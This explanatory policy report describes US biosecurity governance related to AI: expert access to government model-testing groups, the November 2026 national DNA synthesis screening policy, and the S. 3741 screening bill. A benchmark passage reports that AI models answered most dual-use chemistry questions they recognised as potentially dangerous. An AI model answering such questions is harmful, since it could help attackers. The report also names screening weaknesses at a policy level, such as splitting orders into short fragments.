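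Academics also know things that many AI companies don't, such as how often experienced scientists fail to grow a virus and which published instructions leave out an essential step. Officials need this knowledge to judge whether a model's answer would help an attacker. But a warning about a model due out next week is more urgent, so a busy official may postpone a meeting with an academic.

Companies with access to officials have not always got what they wanted. OpenAI lobbied officials to preserve CAISI's power, and in June 2026 it publicly called for the centre to have more resources and responsibilities. Around the same time, officials told the centre to stop publishing its assessments. Access also depends on a company's political standing. In April the White House asked a former Anthropic researcher to resign as head of CAISI only days after he started, and some officials attributed this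 to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to the Journal.

The government gave companies a more formal role in cybersecurity than in biosecurity. McDermott notes that Trump's June order called for a clearinghouse on AI and cybersecurity. A cybersecurity coordination group set up in July 2026 formally includes AI developers. Members of such a group can usually expect to know when it meets and who else belongs, but a company that briefs biosecurity officials may know neither, and a virologist has even less information.

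The difference arises partly because AI developers can find and fix flaws in software, so the government needs their help every day to defend against hacking. Defence against a biological attack depends much more on DNA suppliers, hospitals, public-health laboratories and vaccine manufacturers. The law also makes it easier to include companies in some cybersecurity groups, because Congress lets the Homeland Security Secretary exempt advisory committees from the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA), a power OSTP lacks. It is unclear whether the July group relies on this exemption. A similar group for biology that included only AI developers would leave out most of the people who would have to stop an attack.

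### Briefings and papers

The simplest way for an outsider to reach a closed group is to brief one of its members, which FACA allows as long as the expert gives individual advice. Finding the right person is difficult because the July 2026 policy names no one. An expert has to work from other public sources, such as news of appointments, the contact named in an old Federal Register notice or the speakers at a workshop. Brenner and Idowu are possible contacts at the White House. Chris Fall was director of CAISI in May 2026, though the centre had changed leaders only weeks earlier.

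A technical paper sent to a named official can reach more people than a meeting, because the official can forward it to colleagues in a group whose membership is secret. The paper should make sense to someone who has never met the author and help with a decision the group faces. For the monitoring group, it might offer a method for telling whether a new genome model is more capable than the best one already available. A general warning about AI and pandemics would add little, since the officials have presumably read similar warnings.

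Organisations can also join the NIST AI Consortium, which was called the AI Safety Institute Consortium until May 2026. It has more than 280 members, and one of its six task groups deals with chemical and biological security. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026), NIST asks applicants to send a letter of interest and offer expertise, products, data or models, and it planned to review applications about twice a year from June 2026. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* found that NIST had published no records of the consortium's earlier meetings, goals or achievements. Members get a recognised connection to NIST staff, but outsiders can't tell how much influence it gives them.

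### Working for a laboratory or evaluator

An expert can do some of the government's testing without becoming a federal employee. Most national laboratory staff work for the contractors that run the laboratories, and ten of these laboratories were founding members of TRAINS. A laboratory can sponsor a biologist for a clearance, so working at one is probably the most direct route into classified testing. The biologist gives up some freedom, because the Energy Department and its contractors largely decide what the biologist works on and publishes.

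Private evaluators offer another route. In October 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISSI. Experts chose the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Many of the questions concern chemistry with both harmless and dangerous uses, such as a process that could make either a useful material or a harmful one. Scale tested about 30 advanced models. A typical model answered about half the questions correctly, and the best about 67 per cent. The models also answered most of the questions they recognised as potentially dangerous, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

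Scale had started talking to AISI soon after the institute opened. Scale asked which area of national security to begin with, and the government chose chemistry. The two signed a cooperative research and development agreement, which they announced in February 2025. Under this kind of agreement, a federal laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and expertise but cannot pay its partner, so Scale needed enough money to work for twenty months without federal payment. Few university groups could do this, but their members can write or review questions for a company that does. Scale says it could easily build similar tests in other fields, which might include biology if officials asked.

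### Temporary government posts

An expert has to join the government to become a member of a closed group. There are three common ways to join for a limited time.

| Post | Who can take it | Usual length | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy fellowship | Mostly scientists and engineers early or midway in their careers | One or two years | The fellowship programme or the host agency |
| Assignment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Employees of universities, state, local and tribal governments, federally funded research centres and some non-profits | Up to two years, with a possible two-year extension | The home employer, the agency or both |
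| Special government employee | Anyone an agency appoints, including company employees | No more than 130 days in any 365 | The agency, or nobody |

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act suits academics best, because they can keep their university jobs and salaries while they work for an agency. For-profit companies cannot send people this way. Their employees can become special government employees and keep their outside jobs, but this creates more conflicts of interest. This status may also keep them out of an interagency group, because FACA's exemption does not cover groups that include someone who works only a few days a month for half a year. Officials could still ask them for advice.

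The main ethics rule is a criminal law, section 208 of title 18 of the US Code. It bars federal employees, including people in most temporary posts, from working on a particular matter that would affect their own financial interests or those of a spouse, a minor child or an outside employer. A professor on assignment to NIH from Stanford could not help decide whether Stanford gets a grant. But a federal regulation allows academics who are on leave from a university to work on general rules that affect it in the same way as other universities, so the professor could probably help write biosafety rules for every laboratory.

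An employee of an AI company would face tighter limits. They could probably join a broad discussion of pandemic preparedness, but a testing policy aimed at AI developers could directly affect their employer, so they would have to stay out of it or get a waiver. This may be one reason officials prefer briefings from companies, which can discuss the same policy freely as outsiders.

People who leave government can usually go on discussing general policy. However, they may never represent someone else before the government on a specific contract, grant or lawsuit that they worked on as officials, and senior staff must wait before contacting their old agency on others' behalf. Experience in government can be useful after people leave. Stephanie Guerra worked at OSTP and then built up the government's ability to test AI models at NIST before joining RAND. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era*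 (2026), an interview about a new strategy for the field, Guerra credits this experience with giving a realistic sense of the risks.

Trump's June 2026 memorandum may add another route. He gave the government's personnel office until early October 2026 to begin setting up a reserve of outside AI experts who could help with national-security problems. The memorandum does not specify whether biologists would qualify, how members would get clearances or which ethics rules would apply.

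## The November 2026 national policy on synthetic DNA screening

In May 2025 President Trump gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the 2024 framework on screening orders for synthetic DNA, so a new version was due in early August. The White House published it on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. OSTP appears to have issued neither a request for information nor a draft for comment in that time. Outside experts advised OSTP in unsolicited papers and in a response to a request on a different subject. The policy is stricter in several places than these experts had requested, and it leaves many technical decisions to NIST.

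### Which rules applied in the meantime

In January 2025 Trump revoked the order under which OSTP wrote the 2024 framework, and specialists disagreed about whether the framework was still in force. In March experts at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security asked the administration to confirm that it was. In October *Response to AI Regulatory Reform RFI* (Hopkins, Mehta and Cicero, 2025), from the same centre, said that the government had rescinded the framework in January. The paper assumed that HHS's voluntary 2023 guidance still applied, though Trump's May order did not settle whether it did.

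A year later, Ram (2026) treated the framework as still in force. Ram warned suppliers in the legal news service Law360 on 2 October 2026 that from 13 October they would have to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, including ones that resemble nothing on a government list. The guidance meant to make this workable had not come out. Rutgers University told its researchers that the framework's minimum strand length for screening would also drop from 200 nucleotides to 50 on that date. A supplier that agreed with Ram, rather than with Hopkins and colleagues, needed better software by mid-October. The White House published the new policy 23 days after 13 October.

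Officials said very little in public. On its page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, ASPR, the HHS preparedness office, said only that agencies would revise or replace the framework and that it would update the page when the new one was ready. In June 2026, Senator Ossoff sent OSTP a letter asking whether it was considering tighter rules on DNA synthesis and what further authority it needed from Congress (Office of Senator Ossoff, 2026). That same month, Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) still described the path forward as uncertain in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*. The loss of White House biosecurity staff may explain part of the delay, but OSTP does not seem to have given a reason.

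The wait for a new federal rule hurt suppliers that screened carefully. Gammack, who runs a DNA supplier, explained in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away. A competitor that skips the checks may then win the sale. The rule would have steered grant-funded customers towards companies like Gammack's, but for eighteen months nobody could say when it would arrive or what it would require.

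### Advice without a docket

OSTP had no legal duty to consult anyone about a funding condition. If it had opened a docket, the organisations that follow this subject would almost certainly have submitted comments. Instead, they wrote to OSTP unprompted or looked for another relevant docket. Officials may also have talked to some of them in private.

EBRC, the partnership that had run the 2024 screening workshops, set out a plan in June 2025, while the 90 days were still running. In *Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening elements of EO 14292*, its director for security programmes, Mackelprang (2025), based the plan on the principle that an assessor can judge suppliers only on requirements that are clearly defined, measurable and covered by an existing test. Sequence screening already qualified, because NIST had made a test dataset and suppliers broadly accepted the pass marks. Customer checks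 did not; suppliers disagreed, for example, about which suspicious orders they should report to the FBI.

EBRC therefore wanted independent testing to cover only sequence screening at first. From 1 January 2026, or April at the latest, researchers with federal funding would buy only from suppliers that had passed such a test. For everything else, including customer checks, record keeping and computer security, suppliers would publicly declare that they followed the government's recommended practices. Meanwhile, NIST and industry would write standards for those practices so that testing could expand later.

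Mackelprang also compared three ways of checking a supplier.

- In a proficiency test, an assessor sends the supplier a set of sequences and grades its answers. This is cheap and nearly ready, but the supplier knows it is taking a test.
- In an audit, an outsider inspects the supplier's systems and records. Only an audit can cover every part of screening, but it exposes private information and depends on honest records.
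- In a stress test, an assessor places realistic orders under invented customer profiles. This shows what a supplier does on an ordinary day. The assessor needs plausible names, payment methods and delivery addresses, and some orders may end in a report to the FBI, so the bureau has to agree in advance how it will treat them.

EBRC was already running its own stress test and wanted the government to appoint an office that could support such work. Its only request on audits was for money to find out what they would involve and cost.

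Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy organisation in Washington, sent a more demanding list on 9 July. In *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework*, Weathers (2025) recommended that NIST or another agency accredit private assessors to audit suppliers and place undercover orders. Weathers presented this to a Republican White House as a competitive market in testing. Weathers also asked OSTP to cover all federally funded research, since a rule for the life sciences alone might miss industrial biotechnology. Two further proposals had a deadline of October 2026: an agency should set up a way to detect split orders, and makers of benchtop synthesisers should build machines that send a log of what they make to a monitoring system. The policy came out after that deadline.

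### The 2025 request on AI regulation

On 26 September 2025, almost eight weeks after its DNA screening framework was due, OSTP published an RFI on regulatory reform for AI. In one question, it asked what clarification would help where unclear guidance on existing rules was holding AI back. The Johns Hopkins centre and colleagues used this official channel to reply, on 27 October, that OSTP should release the overdue framework.

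The argument worked, though the connection was a little strained. Companies that use AI to design medicines need synthetic DNA to test their designs. With a clear rule, suppliers would know what was required of them, and AI developers would know that someone was controlling the biological risks later in the process. The rule would also favour American suppliers, many of which already screened voluntarily, over foreign competitors that wanted to sell to federally funded laboratories. The answer put the office's missed deadline on its own public record, which a private memo could not have done.

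Their other request was about legal liability. If a chatbot helps someone build a biological weapon, victims might sue its developer for negligence, and a court might ask whether the company had followed the industry's best practices. Small developers often can't afford the tests that the largest companies run. Hopkins and colleagues proposed that CAISI write biosecurity standards after taking public comments, and that private evaluators, approved through NIST's existing laboratory accreditation programme, certify models against them. They thought CAISI could not test a large number of models itself. A certificate would be strong evidence of reasonable care. They preferred this to a California bill, SB 813, which they thought would let developers look for the most lenient certifier.

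That argument applies to DNA suppliers too, and Weathers had suggested the same NIST accreditation programme for them. In November 2026, the White House instead gave the checking to NIST itself.

### What the policy requires

The National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, numbered NSTM-6, covers anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding, directly or through another institution. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* and CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* both describe its provisions. Once the policy is fully in force, an order from a university laboratory with a federal grant will go roughly as follows.

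1. The laboratory picks a company from a public list of "Adherent Suppliers", which HHS maintains with the Department of Agriculture.
2. The supplier verifies who the customer is. If the order is for 50 nucleotides or more, the supplier also submits it to a "screener" that NIST has verified.
3. The screener looks for sequences of concern, which NIST will define through a list and an algorithm. It reports flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI.
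4. The supplier reports any concerns it can't resolve and keeps its records for at least eight years.

Benchtop synthesisers must refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised. They may work offline only to a limited extent, under conditions that NIST has verified. The White House's position on this is much closer to that of the large DNA supplier that wanted connected machines in 2022 than to that of the manufacturer that objected.

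The eight-year rule on records also reverses the cut to three years that commenters persuaded HHS to make in 2023. The rule will change little for members of the IGSC, the suppliers' trade group, because the group already required them to keep records for eight years.

A violator can lose federal funding immediately and be ineligible for further funding for up to five years, as under the July 2026 policy on dangerous pathogen research. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. The policy also ties compliance to federal payments under the False Claims Act, so a university that wrongly certifies compliance could face a fraud suit.

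The government will phase in the requirements over 340 days, and they will take full effect in October 2027. According to CITI Program, the policy will not supersede the relevant parts of HHS's 2023 guidance until then. This implies that the guidance has been in effect all along, as Hopkins and colleagues assumed.

The White House wrote the policy with AI in mind, but the Congressional Research Service notes that it places duties on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on developers of AI models or biological design software.

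### EBRC's requests and the final policy

EBRC's memo is specific enough to compare with the policy line by line.

| EBRC's request, June 2025 | Policy, November 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Federally funded researchers buy only from suppliers that meet the rules | The same, covering DNA, RNA and benchtop machines | Adopted |
| Independent third parties test suppliers' sequence screening | NIST verifies the screeners that suppliers must use | Changed |
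| Suppliers declare that they follow all other practices | Suppliers must qualify for a federal list, and NIST tests them | Exceeded |
| A third party hosts the suppliers' declarations | HHS and the Department of Agriculture keep the list of suppliers | Changed |
| Suppliers report a refused order if concerns remain and the customer may break the law | Suppliers report unresolved concerns, and screeners report flagged orders directly | Exceeded |
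| NIST works with industry to base the definition of a sequence of concern on hazard | NIST maintains a list and an algorithm | Changed |
| "Reasonable" enforcement | Loss of funding and up to five years' ineligibility | Exceeded |
| Government funds NIST to develop standards for every part of screening | NIST gets the work, "subject to the availability of funding" | Changed |
| Government pays for a study of what audits would involve | None in NTI's account | Apparently ignored |
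| Start on 1 January 2026, or April at the latest | Full force in October 2027 | Changed, by 21 months |

The White House plainly adopted only one request, the funding condition, and this is poor evidence of influence because the condition was already in the 2024 framework and in Trump's May order. The order also required enforcement and "verifiable" screening, a phrase that Mackelprang quoted with approval. The 50-nucleotide threshold also came from the 2024 framework. EBRC's most distinctive idea was to test what assessors could already measure and accept declarations for the rest, but the White House did not keep that division. CITI Program writes that the new system no longer relies "primarily" on self-attestation, so suppliers may still vouch for themselves on some points, but NIST is supposed to test them as well.

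None of this proves that officials ignored the memo. They may have read it, agreed that testing was feasible and decided that a federal agency should do it. NIST would also overcome some of the obstacles to stress tests more easily, since it can ask the FBI to cooperate as a fellow federal agency.

EBRC probably had more influence through its 2024 technical work with NIST than through the memo. The White House could hardly have required verified screening if nobody had known how to verify it. An official drafting the policy could rely on the test dataset from that work without reading the memo.

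The advocacy paper by Weathers came closer to the policy on some points, such as undercover testing and the controls on benchtop machines. But HHS's 2022 consultation already included the idea of connecting those machines to outside screening. The paper's proposal to cover all federal research failed. NTI mentions no system for detecting split orders, although the White House had promised one in its AI Action Plan.

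*Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) also recommended using federal purchasing rules and NIST's benchmarks. It appeared online in August 2026, when the policy was probably close to finished, so it is better read as a sign of what specialists then expected than as a cause of the policy.

### Reactions

Experts responded to the policy with "tempered praise", according to the subheading of a *Science* article by Phie Jacobs, as reproduced in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of the article, reports that Drew Endy of Stanford University considered the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. It also reports that Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed the policy because it would make DNA harder to misuse, but found some of its key terms vague.

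Esvelt's main technical worry was that an attacker could get around the 50-nucleotide threshold by ordering many shorter pieces from different suppliers and joining them. Commenters had objected that HHS's 20-nucleotide proposal would cause false alarms. That was probably a real obstacle for the software of the time, but shorter pieces have since become more useful. The day after the policy came out, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) of Sentinel Bio, which funds work on DNA security, wrote in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that researchers could now assemble genomes from short strands. They concluded that screening gene-length orders was no longer enough by itself.

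Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that laboratories already have benchtop synthesisers, 王 reports. The controls apply to new machines, and the government only encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old ones. Gronvall also noted that the policy applies only in the United States and that scientists can alter a pathogen in many ways without ordering synthetic DNA. Gronvall wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in a pandemic of any origin.

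The policy's critics all objected to its coverage, because companies, private laboratories and individuals without federal life-sciences funding can still buy from any supplier. The White House wrote that agencies should carry out the policy in a way that "encourages its applicability to all synthetic nucleic acid orders", but NTI found no mechanism for doing so. Esvelt hoped that suppliers would screen every customer once they had built a system for the federally funded ones. This is plausible for a company that serves both markets, because running two systems would be inconvenient, but a supplier with only private customers has no such reason to screen. By the time the policy came out, many advocates had already turned to Congress. In June, FAI's open letter *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) had asked for mandatory screening. Its signatories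 included DNA suppliers, scientists such as Endy, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI.

NTI called the system "workable" and particularly liked its penalties and its treatment of benchtop machines. But the White House committed only to a review at least every four years, while NTI had requested one every two years in 2025. Four years is slow for a technology whose weak points may change within months.

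The public list of approved suppliers could help attackers, a drawback that the reactions did not discuss at length. Monrad and colleagues want a would-be attacker to remain unsure which suppliers might let a dangerous order through. Researchers need the list to follow the rules, but an attacker can also use it to see which suppliers are missing. Some unlisted companies will screen orders well, so the list is an imperfect guide for both researchers and attackers.

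### What NIST must decide

The policy requires NIST to write the standards for screening, verify screeners, maintain the list and algorithm for sequences of concern, test screeners and suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them, and standardise how quickly and in what form people report suspicious orders. NIST must also decide when a benchtop machine may work offline. According to 王, Endy told *Science* that this was a great deal of work for a short time and that the money was uncertain. Weathers had anticipated the problem in July 2025 and advised OSTP to find funds within NIST's existing budget, without waiting for Congress.

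The timetable looks tight even with enough funding. In June 2025, Mackelprang estimated that a proper test of customer checks would take 12 to 18 months if NIST and its partners had enough resources, but the phase-in lasts only about 11 months. NIST may be nearly ready if it kept working on customer checks during the long wait for the policy. Otherwise, suppliers may have to prove their compliance before anyone has decided how to measure it.

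The choice of test sequences may matter most for AI. EBRC wanted assessors to avoid sequences that the definition leaves unclear, which is fair to suppliers. But a screener could pass a test of clear cases and still miss a toxin that software has redesigned to look unfamiliar. NTI wants Congress to authorise NIST to test screeners against AI-designed sequences. Protein designers could help now by telling NIST which kinds of redesign current screening software misses, and how often it raises false alarms when adjusted to catch them.

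NIST will also have to decide which genes belong on its list, a job that HHS had repeatedly left to industry. Mackelprang proposed including bacterial and fungal genes only if experiments have directly linked them to disease, which would spare suppliers many pointless investigations of genes for basic metabolism. Newly designed proteins have no experimental record, so NIST would need another criterion for them. Microbiologists can contribute evidence about particular genes, but a public docket is the wrong place to point out a dangerous gene that the list omits. Weathers wanted the full database kept from the public, with a partial version that developers could use to train and check their software.

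People who handle orders have the most useful knowledge about reporting and customer checks. EBRC had suggested a guide to the evidence that a customer is legitimate, which varies a lot between countries and between universities and start-ups. Institutional biosafety officers could explain what they can realistically verify, and Esvelt expects the policy to give them much more work.

No law requires NIST to take public comments on any of this, and NTI does not mention a comment period. But the Congressional Research Service reports that NIST already works with outside partners to improve screening standards, through a project NIST describes in *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*. An expert could start by contacting the project's staff with a dataset, a test method or measured error rates, preferably in the first few months, because NIST has to finish a standard before it can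 verify anyone against it. An expert could also approach the IGSC, which has yet to decide how to fit the policy into its own protocol. IGSC members also apply that protocol to private customers.

Suppliers and screening companies have the strongest reasons to take part, since their sales will depend on the results. Hopkins lists regulatory capture, in which an industry controls the rules meant for it, among the main risks in this field. If NIST sets its pass marks in meetings like the 2024 workshops, independent scientists will need to ask for a place early and will probably have to pay their own costs.

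## The congressional biotechnology commission and the DNA screening bills

OSTP can attach conditions to federal grants, but only Congress can make a DNA supplier screen orders from customers who take no federal money. Biosecurity experts were asking Congress to do this well before the White House published its November 2026 policy. One of their main routes to influencing Congress has been the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), a temporary body Congress set up to review how biotechnology will affect national defence. By the November 2026 elections, their campaign had produced several bills and an open letter signed by the heads of the leading AI companies, but no federal law.

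### A commission with legislators on it

Congress appoints NSCEB's members, who include sitting senators and representatives as well as experts from industry, universities and government. Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, chairs it.

The commission published an interim report in December 2023 and a paper of policy options on AI and biology the following month, and outside groups sent in responses. It has also sought advice, and by August 2026 it had visited 24 states and more than 400 organisations had taken part in its events, according to NSCEB (2026). That summer it began publishing draft bills that nobody had yet introduced, so experts can correct specific wording.

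The Federal Advisory Committee Act covers only advice to the President and agencies, so a commission in the legislative branch can ask outsiders for joint recommendations without following the Act's procedures. The drawback is that the Freedom of Information Act doesn't cover the legislative branch either, so outsiders can't use it to get the commission's records.

Legislators on the commission can turn its ideas into bills themselves. In September 2026 Young and two other commissioners, Representatives Stephanie Bice and Ro Khanna, helped introduce two bills on protecting biological data and infrastructure, according to National Law Review's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure*. The commission also tries to get provisions into the annual defence and spending bills, which are far more likely to pass than a bill on a single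 subject. By its own count, 26 provisions reflecting its recommendations "in full or in part" had become law by August 2026. That count is generous, but none of the other channels for outside advice has a comparable legislative record.

### The joint response of April 2024

On 9 April 2024 the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Scowcroft Institute at Texas A&M University sent the commission a joint response. *Response to the NSCEB's Interim Report and AIxBio Policy Options* (Hopkins, Pannu and colleagues, 2024) supported most of the commission's ideas but called for safeguards to be added to them. It asked the commission to focus first on AI abilities that could help someone bring back an extinct pandemic virus or create a new one.

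Their sharpest disagreement was about timing. The commission had suggested standards for publishing potentially harmful algorithms. Hopkins and colleagues replied that publication is the last step in a project, and that by then collaborators have already shared the dangerous information, often without any security. They wanted the government to review such work before anyone funded or started it.

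The commission published its final report in April 2025, four months after the original due date. The table shows how the report and later bills had treated the main requests by November 2026. The most important of these bills is S. 3741, the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act.

| Request in April 2024 | Later development |
|---|---|
| Require all DNA suppliers and makers of synthesis machines to screen orders and customers | S. 3741 would require it |
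| Require tests of highly capable AI models for pandemic-level risks, and have an agency audit them | No such duty in S. 3741 |
| Set security rules for cloud laboratories, which researchers operate remotely, before or while building a national network | NSCEB recommended a network and the National Science Foundation announced $400 million for one; S. 3741 has no rules specific to these laboratories |
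| Control access to new datasets that increase pandemic risk | A bill based on NSCEB's work would make federal biological data easier to find; NSCEB's summary of it mentions no such controls |
| Consider limits on access to the riskiest biological design tools | Not in S. 3741 |
| Explore a "sandbox", a protected setting for trying out new technology | S. 3741 would create one at NIST to test biosecurity tools and forms of oversight |

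Legislators took up the measures that promote biotechnology more readily than the safeguards Hopkins and colleagues wanted to attach. DNA screening is the main exception, but it is poor evidence that the joint response influenced legislators. The commission had already said in its interim report that it would consider how to put screening practices into law, and Representative Anna Eshoo and Senator Ed Markey had introduced a bill for mandatory standards in July 2023. The day after the joint response, ten House members, five from each party, sent the White House a letter about screening. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) counts that letter among the steps that led to S. 3741.

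The commission's final report has a clearer link to the bill. Evans, Lim and Jeffery (2026), in *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026 is a Major Step*, write that the commission's call for fundamental reform of biosafety and biosecurity oversight partly inspired the bill. They wrote for FAS, one of the four organisations behind the 2024 response, and Evans has worked for the commission. People in this small field move between the bodies that give advice and those that receive it, so it is hard to say where an idea started.

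### What S. 3741 would require

The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would give the Commerce Department a year to write binding rules for anyone who sells synthetic DNA or RNA, or the machines that make it, to people in the United States. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the bill on 29 January 2026.

If a start-up with only private investors orders a gene from a supplier that serves only private customers, the November 2026 policy does not apply to either company. Under S. 3741, the supplier would have to check the sequence against a federal list and verify that the customer is who it claims to be and has a legitimate purpose. Auditors could inspect how the supplier handled the order, and testers could place deceptive orders at random intervals. A supplier that broke the rules could owe up to $750,000,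 and an individual up to $500,000.

The bill would also require Commerce to review the rules at least every two years, as NTI had asked the White House to do with its own policy. OSTP would have 90 days to assess all federal biosafety and biosecurity oversight, talk to industry and academics about its problems, and write a plan to fix them.

Several of the bill's provisions resemble requests that Weathers, of Americans for Responsible Innovation, sent to OSTP in July 2025. These include undercover orders, a way to detect split orders, and the purchasing rule for all recipients of federal funds that the White House left out of its November policy. Weathers and two co-authors published a paper supporting a mandate the day before Cotton and Klobuchar introduced the bill, so they probably knew it was coming. The resemblance and timing don't show who wrote the text, but experts whose proposals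 stall at an agency can evidently take them to Congress.

S. 3741 would give outside scientists a stronger position than any of the executive policies has, because Commerce would be writing regulations and would normally have to answer significant comments. The bill would also create a permanent docket, with privacy protections, where anyone could recommend changes to the list of dangerous sequences. A microbiologist could use it to report a missing gene without making the gap public. However, the bill's explicit exemption from freedom-of-information requests covers only customer information, so Commerce would have to protect scientific information in the recommendations under its general confidentiality standards or another exemption.

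The bill's text also has weak points. *AI can already evade DNA synthesis screening*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the bill controls the sale of benchtop synthesisers but not what buyers then make with them. The White House policy is stricter on this point. The post also objects that the bill says Commerce or an outside body "may" maintain a system for detecting split orders. Suppliers would have to be able to send information to this system, but the bill doesn't clearly require anyone to run it. Commerce could close both gaps through its regulations, though companies opposed to this could argue that Congress had not asked for it.

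### The open letter

On 3 June 2026, the Institute for Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation, two Washington policy institutes, released an open letter supporting mandatory screening. The letter had 69 signatories at first, according to the June newsletter in which NSCEB promoted it. Many more scientists signed later.

The organisers had recruited people who rarely agree. Sayash Kapoor, a co-author of the book *AI Snake Oil*, signed alongside the heads of the AI companies. The former officials included Gerald Parker, who had been Trump's top biosecurity adviser, and Dean Ball, the main staff author of the AI Action Plan. The wording of the text, which FAI published in full, helped them sign together. The signatories conceded that the evidence on AI's present contribution to biological threats was "genuinely mixed" and argued that screening was worthwhile whatever one thought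 of AI. They also wanted suppliers to keep records of orders, so that investigators could trace a threat that had got through. S. 3741, as introduced, does not explicitly require this.

AI companies could easily sign the letter because DNA suppliers and their customers bear the costs of screening. The 2024 joint response had called for both mandatory screening and mandatory testing of AI models, but the letter left out the testing. Its organisers could hardly have gathered the same signatories had they included it. But a legislator might conclude that experts consider DNA screening a sufficient response to AI and biological risk, when several signatories, including Tom Inglesby of Johns Hopkins, have asked for much more.

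### Questions from legislators

Three weeks after the letter came out, Senator Jon Ossoff quoted it in his own letter to OSTP's director, Michael Kratsios. He pointed out that more than 400 days had passed since Trump ordered a new screening framework. He asked when it would be ready and whether existing oversight was enough to prevent the use of AI to develop new biological weapons. He asked for written answers by 17 July and sent copies to three cabinet members and the director of NIST.

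Experts had been asking OSTP the same question about the framework for a year. A senator's letter makes the question harder to ignore, and experts can prompt one with little more than a well-timed briefing or a publication that staff can quote. But Ossoff is a Democrat in a Senate with a Republican majority, so he couldn't compel an answer. OSTP does not appear to have replied publicly, and the framework came out almost four months after his deadline.

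Committee chairs have more power, because they can call hearings and issue subpoenas. National Law Review's *House Bill Seeks Information on Federal Biotechnology Research and Security* (2026) reports that on 9 September 2026 Representatives Brian Babin and Rich McCormick of the House science committee asked the Energy Department, NIH and the National Science Foundation whether they had carried out NSCEB's recommendations and what new powers they needed. A week later McCormick's subcommittee held a public hearing on biotechnology and biosecurity. The House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Balancing Biotechnology Innovation and Biosecurity* (2026) lists the witnesses as Anemone Franz of the American Enterprise Institute, Joshua Hodges of the Hoover Institution and Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins.

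Anyone can read the witnesses' written testimony and watch the recording, but briefings to interagency groups are not public. The committee that now has the House screening bill held its own hearing on AI and biology in December 2025, where Pannu testified. But committees choose who testifies, and three witnesses are a small sample of a field. Most experts who want to influence a bill will have to talk to congressional staff instead, and those conversations are as private as the ones at the White House.

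### Industry support and the risk of capture

DNA suppliers have been among the strongest supporters of a mandate, which raises the concern that large companies want rules their smaller competitors can't afford. In January 2026, Franz and two staff members of Americans for Responsible Innovation published *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz 2026), which gives three reasons to think this danger is small.

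- About four companies control much of the bulk market, but dozens of smaller ones sell specialised products such as very long strands. The cost of manufacturing keeps new companies out of the bulk market more than the cost of screening does.
- Several screening programs are free.
- Regulators could ask less of a start-up that works closely with a few customers and already knows what they are making.

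The point about market structure is the most convincing. Free software helps less than it seems to because the larger expense, as Hovde and colleagues acknowledge, is the skilled staff who review flagged orders. A company with a few hundred orders a month can't spread that cost over as many orders as Twist Bioscience can. A $750,000 penalty would also hurt a start-up far more than a market leader. Flexible rules could help small companies, but somebody has to negotiate them, and large suppliers can afford to send people to every meeting. Ishan Mehta and Hopkins, who take the risk more seriously, want NIST's standards to be public and the market for outside screening services to grow, so that small suppliers can buy screening instead of building their own systems.

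The suppliers reply that they want regulation because their rivals skip screening. Jason Gammack, the chief executive of Ansa Biotechnologies, calls the current arrangement "largely an honor system" and says that one provider's failure can undermine everyone else's work. Hovde and colleagues cite an estimate that a fifth of synthetic DNA orders go unscreened. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that in recent tests several American companies shipped fragments of dangerous viruses to home addresses without asking questions. If some competitors behave this way, a careful supplier has a legitimate reason to want a law, even though it would also profit from one.

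A mandate might also help American suppliers compete with Chinese ones. Researchers told Hovde and colleagues that biotechnology companies were sending more of their cheap bulk orders to China. Under a mandate, Chinese suppliers would have to prove that they met American standards or lose the business.

The industry's support is also less complete than the campaign suggests. Hovde and colleagues name the four large suppliers as Twist, Integrated DNA Technologies, GenScript and Thermo Fisher. Four senior people from Twist signed the open letter, including the chair of the board of the IGSC, the suppliers' trade group. Nobody from GenScript or Thermo Fisher signed, and the only signatory from Integrated DNA Technologies was a staff scientist. These three companies may still support a mandate, but legislators are hearing mostly from the suppliers most committed to screening.

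Capture could also make the rules too weak, which is harder to notice. Suppliers that want a mandate may still prefer easy tests and long grace periods. S. 3741 provides some protection through random testing and annual reports to Congress. But the reports only have to summarize how many suppliers passed, and easier tests would raise that number.

### Where the bills stand

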